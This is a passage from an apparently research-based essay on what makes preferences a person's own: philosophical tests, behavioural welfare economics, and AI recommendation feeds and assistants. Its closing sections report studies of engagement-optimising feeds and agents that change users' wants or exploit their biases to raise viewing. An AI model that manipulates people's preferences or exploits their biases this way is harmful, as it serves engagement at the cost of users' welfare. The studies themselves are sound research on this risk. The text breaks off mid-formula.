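We can compare these accounts by applying them to three people. Hugh smokes and hates it because he wants to stay healthy for his children. Iris smokes and is happy to. Joel grew up in a strict church and wants to sleep with his girlfriend. He condemns this desire and wishes he didn't have it, but only because he is ashamed.

| What makes a desire someone's own | Hugh | Iris | Joel |
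|---|---|---|---|
| They act on it (Caplan) | Smoking | Smoking | Sex if he gives in, abstaining if he doesn't |
| They want it to move them (Frankfurt) | Stopping | Smoking | Abstaining |
| It fits what they value in a cool moment (Watson) | Stopping | Smoking | Sex, if he can see past the shame |
| It reflects what they care about (Sripada) | Stopping, though he may also care about the pleasure of smoking | Smoking | Sex |

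Both Caplan's and Frankfurt's views have unwelcome results. Caplan's treats Hugh's years of failed attempts to quit as a preference for smoking. Frankfurt allows people to form second-order volitions on any basis, even capriciously, so Joel's wish to be rid of his desire counts as much as Hugh's wish to be rid of his. An observer who followed Frankfurt would help Joel suppress a desire that he has no reason of his own to reject.

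All four accounts agree about Iris, but her case may be harder than it looks. Watson asks whether the citizens in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to be content, might have all the right second-order volitions. He concedes that this problem affects his own theory as well as Frankfurt's. If advertising or the addiction itself has led Iris to approve of smoking, she may sincerely defend it even in her calmest moments.

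To tell Hugh from Iris, we could privately offer each a harmless pill that permanently removes the craving. We would expect Hugh to take it and Iris to refuse. Privacy matters because Iris might accept the pill in front of her doctor to avoid disapproval. The test still assumes that people don't take pills to remove desires they would like to keep, but this is a fairly modest assumption.

A similar pill wouldn't distinguish Hugh from Joel, who would be just as eager to lose his sexual desire. To tell them apart, we need to know why each man condemns his desire. We could ask him what is wrong with it apart from other people's disapproval, or see whether he still condemns it after moving somewhere nobody else does. Hugh would still be concerned for his children, while Joel's shame would probably fade. But if Joel's church had taught him well enough, he could answer the question with fluent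 reasons for abstaining, and an interviewer might mistake them for his own values.

Joel may also care about something other than what he says he does. Rudy-Hiller quotes Sripada's suggestion that the puritan might really care about pleasing his family and his church. If that is true of Joel, his condemnation does express a desire of his, but for acceptance rather than chastity. Helping him abstain would satisfy that desire, but so might introducing him to people who would accept him as he is.

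Many people look down on smoking, so some smokers who say in surveys that they want to stop may only be ashamed of smoking. But shame doesn't prove that a wish is superficial, because people are often ashamed of things they also have good reason to avoid. A father who is ashamed of smoking near his baby would still have a reason to stop if nobody else minded.

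## What people would want with better information and reflection

Iris smokes and is happy to, but she may not know what smoking is doing to her lungs. Frankfurt goes by what she endorses as she is now, and Watson adds only that she should be calm and honest with herself. Many philosophers and economists would go by what she would want if she also knew the facts. John Stuart Mill held that if people who know two experiences well prefer one of them, moral reasons aside, that one does more for their well-being. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) lists many successors to Mill and gives two cases that explain their appeal. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable. Someone else doesn't want to eat pineapple, but only because he has never tasted it.

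### Three ways to correct a preference

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which appear in his choices and statements, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although only medicine A would work. His informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks we should judge Ron's welfare by that preference, which is still Ron's own, since it differs from his request only because he made a factual error.

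Harsanyi would determine a drug addict's informed preference from the addict's own careful judgement. If the addict concludes that he would be better off without the drug, his informed preference is to quit, even if he gives in to every urge. His willingness to seek medical help is evidence of this preference. An addict who weighs the same facts and decides to carry on has an informed preference for using the drug. Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's urge to keep washing his hands or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into. More information might not remove these, since a compulsive hand-washer may already know all about germs, so Harsanyi needs a separate reason to exclude them.

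The philosopher Richard Brandt hoped to avoid such judgements by making the correction a psychological test. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, we take something a person wants for its own sake and confront him with the relevant facts, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. We may not praise him, reward him, appeal to anyone's prestige or even relax him, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values. The desire is rational if it survives the test and irrational if it fades. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, although it is not a form of treatment.

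The facts have to be vivid because people can know something without being affected by it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. Another statistic would add nothing to what he knows, but a day on a cancer ward might end his desire to smoke.

But a desire can also survive the facts because it is too entrenched to change. Brandt accepted that a desire learned so early that nothing can remove it counts as rational. Sennett objects that this would make an alcoholic's desire to drink rational even if it persisted after he had lost his family, his job and his friends. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. If Bob's craving belonged there, Brandt's test would not settle whether to count it.

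In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) considers what a fully informed version of a person would advise that person to want. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed version, knows everything about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, and reasons without error. If Lonnie-Plus imagined himself in Lonnie's place, he would want to desire clear fluids. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about Lonnie, which Lonnie-Plus responds to, rather than because Lonnie-Plus has this wish.

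The three tests can give different results. Suppose Bob concludes after careful thought that he should stop smoking, but he still craves cigarettes no matter what facts we show him.

| Account | Question it asks | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | What does he conclude once he has weighed the facts? | He prefers to stop. |
| Brandt | Does the desire survive vivid exposure to the facts? | His desire to smoke is rational. |
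| Railton | What would his informed self want him to want? | It depends on how hard stopping would be for him and what he would gain. |

### Why advice works better than imitation

Taking an informed self's advice can serve a person better than copying what that self would do. Suppose that stopping smoking is worth 10 to Bob, and that the money and trouble of a course of nicotine patches take away 1. He has a 10% chance of stopping without patches and a 30% chance with them, so trying is worth 1 to him on average without patches and 3 − 1 = 2 with them. Bob-Plus, his informed self, has perfect self-control and is certain to stop either way, so he gets 10 without patches and 9 with them. If Bob copied Bob-Plus, he would go without patches and probably fail, whereas Bob-Plus would advise him to buy them.

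*Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* discusses the general problem that people have some reasons only because they are not ideal, and would lose those reasons if they became ideal. Railton's example is curiosity. A man who knows everything has no use for more information, but he would want to want it if he were back in the position of his ignorant self.

Asking the informed self for advice still leaves difficulties. Railton admits that the informed self may be unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being someone less informed, and compares this to the way asking people about their preferences can change their answers. *Good advice and rational action* argues that we can take advice only from other people, because we have no access to what our fully rational selves would say. Bob, for example, could ask a doctor and some former smokers.

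### Can one mind compare all the lives it might lead?

To rank every life open to Bob, an adviser who is Bob's own informed self has to know what each would be like from the inside. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the whole approach unworkable, and the writer Gwern sets out the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. The adviser might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but by his hundredth first kiss he could no longer find out what it would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody. Or he could forget each life before starting the next and recover all his memories at the end. Every first kiss would then be fresh, but he might reach opposite verdicts in different lives and have no obvious way to decide between them.

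The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. People's own character and outlook shape how they judge a life, and the traits that help someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. A woman who remembers decades as a contented nun and decades as a contented gambler has to judge both lives from some outlook, and it is hard to see why that outlook would be neutral.

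Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other way of judging. Gwern also reports two replies from graduate theses. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as we do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that an adviser has to adopt the point of view of a life to assess it. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts remain the most plausible available, though he had not answered every objection to them.

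I find the objection convincing when it is applied to a complete ranking of lives, but Bob only has to compare smoking with quitting. Millions of people have done both. Their memories of craving may have faded, but a dozen of them could still tell him a lot.

### Does the order of learning matter?

Even an adviser who could take in all the facts would have to learn them in some order. Suppose Bob's liking for smoking starts at 0, and each vivid experience moves it halfway from its current level to a new one. An evening with a cheerful 90-year-old smoker moves it towards +10, and a day on a cancer ward moves it towards −10.

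| First experience | Second experience | Liking after the first | Liking after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheerful smoker | The cancer ward | +5 | −2.5 |
| The cancer ward | The cheerful smoker | −5 | +2.5 |

He has had the same two experiences in both cases, yet he ends up disliking smoking in one and liking it in the other. Repeating the experiences in turn, as Brandt's test might require, would not help, because the last one would always determine whether he liked or disliked smoking.

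Railton thinks we can predict how someone's desires would respond to one new fact, and that we might reach the fully informed self through many such steps. He concedes that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and calls that a big "if". A commenter on Gwern's article proposes that when some informed selves recommend one life and some another, we should say that neither life is better. In the example, Bob's informed selves disagree about whether he should smoke, so he would get no advice on that, but they might still agree that he should use patches if he tried to stop.

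### Is the informed self still the same person?

Full information could also change someone so much that his new tastes would be no guide to his present ones. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes David, who is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, which has only dull news. He doesn't know about a music festival nearby. Railton's account seems to imply that a fully informed David would want him to go, and Zhuang asks how we could know that. If only the informed David can tell, the account relies on a personal preference it doesn't explain. If we rely on David's present love of music, what is good for him depends on his present attitudes, which Railton wanted to avoid. And if David would love music only after full information had changed him, it is unclear why he should go tonight, when he would feel nothing.

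Sobel's discussion suggests an answer to the last point. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and nobody feels that a dish is foreign to his nature just because he hasn't yet discovered that he likes it. This reply works well if David would enjoy the festival as he is, but it is weak if he would first need years of musical training. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* sets a limit by requiring that the ends we use to judge a person's life not be completely alien to his own.

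David Enoch, as Sobel reports, asks why anyone who thinks things are good for us because we want them should correct our wants at all. We replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right. Likewise, if a person's wants determine what is good for her, improving them doesn't seem to make them any more accurate.

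Sobel answers that people can be right or wrong about what their options are like. Someone running a careful ice cream tasting has people cleanse their palates and varies the order of the flavours so that they taste each one as it is. She does this without having decided which flavour should win. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. If Iris wants cigarettes as a harmless pleasure, then in this sense she does not want real cigarettes, because they are harmful.

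I think this is the best justification for correcting preferences, but it covers only mistakes about the options. It supports telling Iris about cancer. If Bob accurately pictures the cigarette, the cough and the hospital ward and still wants to smoke, it gives us no reason to ignore his craving.

### Stripping away biases

Economists who study bias often try something similar, which Hausman calls preference purification. When a person's choices conflict, these economists treat some of them as mistakes and work out what she would have chosen without the mistakes. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that people often choose badly because they lack full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability or complete self-control. Thaler and Sunstein want policy to make people better off by those people's own judgement.

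Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have underlying preferences that better information and reflection would reveal. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. In another, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, regardless of what time the snack would arrive. Both differences are hard to defend, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether an apple is a more rational choice than a Mars bar.

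Infante and his co-authors argue that purification assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences of its own, inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain why owning a mug raises its value to someone, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would reason its way to the correct value. Infante and his co-authors accept purification in simpler cases. If two energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, we can safely assume that a customer who pays more by accident would rather have paid less.

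Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, paraphrases Sunstein as replying that people's errors are so obvious, and the harm so serious, that we can manage without a definition of error. *Behavioral welfare economics* puts the case more carefully, as a search for principles that people can agree on while disagreeing about fundamentals. That is reasonable when a smoker thinks cigarettes are harmless, but it doesn't help with the mug, because there is no obvious error to agree on.

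Bernheim's more exact reply, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), keeps his and Rangel's rule of discarding only choices that rest on a misunderstanding, as Sugden explains. Sugden accepts this rule in simple cases. If Norma takes a box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas, and would have taken a box of apples had she looked inside, the apples are probably better for her.

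Bernheim and Sugden disagree about how to treat choices that involve compound interest. At 7% a year, $100 grows to about $761 in 30 years. Suppose Norma values an investment more when she hears "$761 in 30 years" than when she hears "7% a year for 30 years". If she turns out not to understand compound interest, Bernheim would trust the first valuation. Sugden replies that a final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and that neither is more correct. Norma probably doesn't calculate the final sum and then decide how much it is worth to her after a 30-year wait, so there may be no mistaken calculation to correct.

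Bernheim seems right if Norma adds up 30 payments of $7 and expects $310, because she is wrong about what she will receive. If she doesn't estimate the total and judges only by whether 7% sounds generous, Sugden's objection is stronger. We could show her both descriptions and ask again, but her answer would be a new judgement made with help, and might not be one she had all along.

Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach by redefining the corrected preference. As Sugden summarises her view, it is the preference a person would reach by reasoning well from their present interests, so it need not already exist in their mind. Sugden replies that those interests may shift with passing cues as much as the person's choice of snack does. *The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to avoid assuming an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's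 attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. An economist can say that a student's two prices for one mug don't fit together without supposing that an agent inside the student knows the right price. But setting both prices at $3.12 would make them fit as well as setting both at $7.12.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that economists choose between two principles when they infer what is good for people. They can insist that what is good for someone doesn't vary with context, or they can defer to the consumer. They can't do both in the case of the mug, because the consumer's valuation of it varies with context.

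### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden proposes asking what people have the opportunity to get, instead of trying to find out what they really want. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 70 you will want to go on a world cruise, pay for care or leave money for stray dogs, but you can already see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one. He thinks citizens likewise have reason to want an economy that gives them more opportunities, even if their later choices are inconsistent.

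Sugden addresses this argument to citizens who are deciding what arrangements to agree on, not to an official deciding what is good for them. For tobacco, it seems to favour letting Bob choose whether to buy cigarettes, patches or a place at a clinic. Sunstein objects that the kind of life people are able to have matters most, so the fact that an exchange is voluntary isn't enough to justify it.

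Another difficulty is that some people want fewer opportunities. The Philippine smokers who put money at risk chose to make their own later smoking more expensive. The contract was an extra opportunity when they signed it but restricted them afterwards, so counting opportunities doesn't tell us whether it was good for them. Sugden's view also gives little guidance to an assistant that is shopping for Bob, because the assistant has to decide whether to buy the cigarettes, not just whether Bob should have the opportunity to buy them.

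### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously turning against what they can't have. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit five times might decide that he never wanted to. He then buys cigarettes, says he likes them, and is glad to be a smoker. His choices, his words and his wishes about his desires all agree, so an observer who looked only for conflict between them would see no reason to question them.

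Giving a smoker more information may change nothing, since he already knows smoking is dangerous and that other people quit. Poverty and discrimination raise the same problem on a much larger scale. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she has no interest in studying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories which identify welfare with happiness can be too uncritical of arrangements in which people are happy despite being oppressed.

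Elster suggested looking at what happens when circumstances change. Suppose a man who prefers the country moves to a city and comes to prefer the city. If he moves back and prefers the country again, he was probably just adapting to wherever he lived. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something about the two. We could similarly offer the contented smoker an easy way to quit and see whether his old wish to quit returns. This would be useful but inconclusive evidence, because the offer itself might create the wish.

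Adapting to what is possible is often sensible. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess has not deceived herself, and it would be cruel to tell her that she still really wants to run. Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their desires from those, like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, whose desires change without their noticing. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know how someone's desires formed, and her choices and present opinions may not show that.

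Someone who claims to know other people's corrected preferences can use that claim to overrule those people. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers could ignore what people actually want, and even oppress them, in the name of their "real" selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the milder point that paternalism is hard to avoid once anyone but the person concerned decides which preferences count. It helps to separate measuring these preferences from acting on them. Infante and his co-authors point out that Hausman supports using purified preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about governments using nudges. Similarly, a doctor who believes a patient would choose surgery if she understood it still needs her consent.

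### Reflection as a procedure for AI

Researchers worried about very powerful AI have tried to turn reflection into a procedure a machine could follow. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or it could not predict them well.

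In Yudkowsky's simplest case, someone asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give her box B, just as a doctor should give Ron medicine A. Predicting how a whole population would think after decades of growth is harder. Gwern observes that extrapolated volition is similar enough to the fully informed self that criticism of one may apply to the other. The problem of order does seem to apply to both, because a system that simulates people learning must decide what they learn first.

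In 2012 Paul Christiano suggested defining an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after thinking for a very long time in a simulated environment, with enormous computing power to help. The AI could act on its best guess about the result without running the simulation. In 2014 he proposed "approval-directed" systems, which take whatever action an overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The overseer judges what the system should do in its actual position, as Bob-Plus judges what Bob should do about the patches. Both proposals avoid having to separate wants from biases in a record of past behaviour, but they rely on the reflecting person to notice his own biases.

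Other researchers have asked real people for considered judgements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to contentious requests, such as for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked what they thought was important to pay attention to, and wrote a statement of the value behind each answer. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people considered wiser. Most participants (89%) thought the result was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. That is encouraging about the process, but people can consider a vote fair even if it doesn't find what anyone would want on reflection.

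A method for working out what people would choose after more thought is difficult to check against their behaviour. Ellis and Huang's test scored predictions of actual choices, so an agent that correctly predicted someone's considered choice would have lost marks whenever that person chose differently in haste.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from reasons and values, often when somebody asks, and these preferences change over time and conflict across situations. The researchers would instead have an AI assistant follow standards for being a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. This reduces the need to discover an already formed set of wants in each user. Somebody still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what makes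 an agreement fair.

### Who decides what counts as good reflection?

Every one of these procedures needs a similar decision before it can start.

| Procedure | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi's informed preferences | Which preferences are spurious |
| Brandt's exposure to facts | Which facts are relevant and how often to repeat them |
| Railton's informed adviser | The order of learning, if it matters |
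| Preference purification | Which influences on a choice are errors |
| Extrapolated volition | What counts as growth, and how much agreement is enough |
| Christiano's long reflection | Who reflects, in what surroundings, and when to stop |
| Judgements of wisdom | Who judges, and which values they compare |

Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argues that choosing between idealisations requires looking at their results, and so relying on some other standard. Sobel's ice cream tasting shows that this is too strong, because we can favour an idealisation for giving an accurate picture of the options, whichever option wins. But accuracy doesn't clearly justify every condition placed on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires a calm mood as well as full information. Most people would accept the need for calm in Bob's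 decision about smoking, but it is less obviously right for someone deciding whether to leave a violent husband, who may see her situation most clearly when she is angry.

It is also hard to say where to stop correcting people's preferences. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for correcting ignorance apply equally to giving the future too little weight, or to wanting what helps us reproduce at the expense of our welfare. It concludes that correcting those too would lead us to judge people's lives by their happiness, the standard Harsanyi had set out to replace.

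Bob may change his mind about which kind of reflection to trust, and we can't ask his informed self without first choosing how to inform him. We can, however, check whether several reasonable procedures lead to the same conclusion. They probably would for a smoker who has never heard of lung cancer. Iris might learn the facts, spend time with people who have quit, think it over for a year and go on smoking. Anyone who still insisted that she didn't really want to smoke would need some standard other than her own reflection.

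## Acting on inferred wants: recommendation feeds and AI assistants

An economist who misjudges what Iris wants may recommend the wrong tax. A recommendation feed acts on its estimate of her wants within seconds by choosing what she sees next, and her reaction becomes new evidence. An AI assistant may also buy things for her. If either system treats a craving as a want, it will supply more of what she craves. She will probably take it, which will seem to confirm the estimate.

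### One feed for two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away. In their model, a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can still make them worse off, because it measures their happiness by how long they stay.

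The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. To watch a video, she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. While she is still interested, a video is worth v on average to her reflective self, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. Each video also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self so strongly that she watches the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

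On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos before her reflective self has had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) because her impulsive self keeps going. This gives

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, her reflective self never opens the app.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She gains 1 from each of the first ten videos, on average, and loses 1 on each video after that.

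| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0, because 29 would cost her more than she gained | 0 |

If a platform showed this user increasingly moreish videos, her viewing would nearly double, then fall to zero when she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

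The platform could instead have built a feed with no moreishness that held her reflective self's interest for 19 videos on average. She would still watch 19, but her benefit would be 19 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these two feeds if it measures only viewing time.

Moreish videos can be good for her, because what hooks people is often enjoyable too. If v is 2 + p in the same example, her benefit rises from 10 to about 14.7 as p rises to 0.68, then falls to zero at about 0.95. Longer viewing is a sign of greater benefit only until p reaches 0.68, so the platform needs other evidence to know when to stop raising p.

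Kleinberg and colleagues treat what a person wants on reflection as what they actually want. Gruber and Köszegi make a similar choice when they judge smokers' welfare by long-run preferences. Both choices are normative assumptions that behaviour can't establish.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In early 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The company's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site than a list of the latest tweets. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this ranking also showed people the tweets they said they wanted, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023).

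The researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

People liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, so a platform can learn something from engagement about what users want. But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the latest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. People may well reply to a tweet because it annoys them, and a system that counts replies will then show them more tweets like it.

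Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore leave people hearing less from those who disagree with them. Some may want that, even on reflection, while others might see the preference as a failing in themselves. The result may also depend on the small pool of tweets, since each person had only about twenty, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility to opponents in the feed without showing people more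 from their own side.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Answering a survey has no consequences, so a user who says she wants less of something might still choose it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people a way to act on such a wish. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

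The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Cutting down evidently made people want the apps less later, as Becker and Murphy's model of addiction predicts. But people who knew the payments were coming cut down beforehand by only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicted for people who took full account of their habits.

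Another random group could set daily time limits on their own phones. An app locked once they reached its limit, and changes to a limit took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use this feature, but 78% set limits that restricted them and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Only 11% of smokers in the Philippine trial signed a contract to quit, but that contract put their savings at risk, whereas these limits were free and easy to change.

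Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. They estimate that such problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes by which the limits reduced use because, in their model, each extra minute today also raises demand tomorrow. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The experiment measured the 22-minute reduction directly, but the surveys walked people through setting limits, and the researchers think that simply offering the feature would have reduced use less.

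Individuals also differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Designers who assumed that everyone was overusing their feed would be wrong about many of these people.

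People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. The same paper estimates that self-control problems cost Americans about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The people paid to cut down scored slightly higher on an index of well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and life satisfaction did not detectably change.

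### Liking an AI less and missing it more

People now return every day to AI assistants as well as feeds. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal for some people, and colder and more formal for others. A separate group of 1,506 talked to it only once.

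In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, people who talked to the warm versions became more likely to feel sad when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster than with the cold versions. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

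Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, and Kirk and colleagues think the two diverged in this trial. Part of the evidence is ambiguous, because the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, and it is normal to be sad when something ends. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the AI, so it can't show how much more they would have chosen to use a warm one.

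Developers usually train AI systems on people's judgements of short exchanges. Someone who rates a warm reply highly on the first day is sincere, but her rating overstates how much she will like that warmth a month later. Developers who rely on early ratings can therefore misjudge what users want.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used AI companions heavily tended to continue, and that continued use was associated with lower well-being later. The associations were small and barely statistically significant. The study also didn't assign people to use the companions, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain the results.

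### Choices or instructions?

Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. She may get a non-refundable ticket with a dreadful layover because she didn't think to rule that out. Her past bookings might have shown that she always pays to avoid long layovers.

In their lottery experiment, which ran from February to April 2026, agents that learned from past choices were right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for agents that learned from written instructions. But an AI that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so the choices added only nine percentage points and the instructions six. The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest.

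The hardest people to predict were those whose choices showed an inconsistency named after the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If she maximises expected utility, she should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because both probabilities have been divided by four. But many people who prefer the guaranteed $30 switch to the 20% chance of $40.

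Ellis and Huang counted up to four such inconsistencies per person. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices. The researchers suggest that people with inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

People were also poor at judging which agent was more accurate. When the two agents differed in accuracy, only 56% of participants chose the more accurate one to act for them, which is not statistically better than chance.

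An agent that has both a customer's history and written instructions must decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of such cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang link this difference to training. Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, which Ellis and Huang think give priority to a user's stated goals, while OpenAI relies on human ratings. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Two customers with the same history and instructions could therefore receive different purchases because they use different companies' assistants.

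The conflict would be greater for Bob. An assistant going by his shopping history would buy him cigarettes, but he might have instructed it never to buy them. Choosing between lotteries involves little temptation, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant should trust his history or his instructions.

### Changing the wants it measures

A system that acts on people's wants may also change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. Suppose that showing him some lowers his satisfaction by 100 on the first day and, once he is converted, raises it by 100 on each later day. A day without them is worth 0. Over three days the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his total satisfaction, judged each day by what he wants that day, will convert him, even though he would have refused at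 the start.

Carroll and colleagues argue that feeds trained to maximise engagement over time have an incentive to change what users want, because they count each click as evidence of what the user wants at that moment. Planning only one or two days ahead would remove this incentive but create others. For example, a misleading headline wins a click today but loses the reader's trust next month, and only a system that plans a month ahead will take that loss into account. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait.

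Using only his original wants doesn't solve the problem either. If he already loves conspiracy theories when the system first measures his wants, it will keep showing them to him and try to win him back if he loses interest. The numbers also can't show which changes are bad, because the same numbers could describe a man who hates his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. Few people would object to a system that kept him at it.

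These are invented cases, and the evidence that feeds change people's deeper attitudes is mixed. Allcott and colleagues showed that using social media raises later demand for it. But Milli and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility within three months. That study compared users when everyone's posts already responded to what the ranking rewarded, so it couldn't detect an influence on the whole network.

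### Exploiting known biases

To correct for a person's biases, a system has to know what they are, but it can use the same knowledge to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that people care about, such as its story, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The probability that she finishes it is

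exp(−D² − B²),

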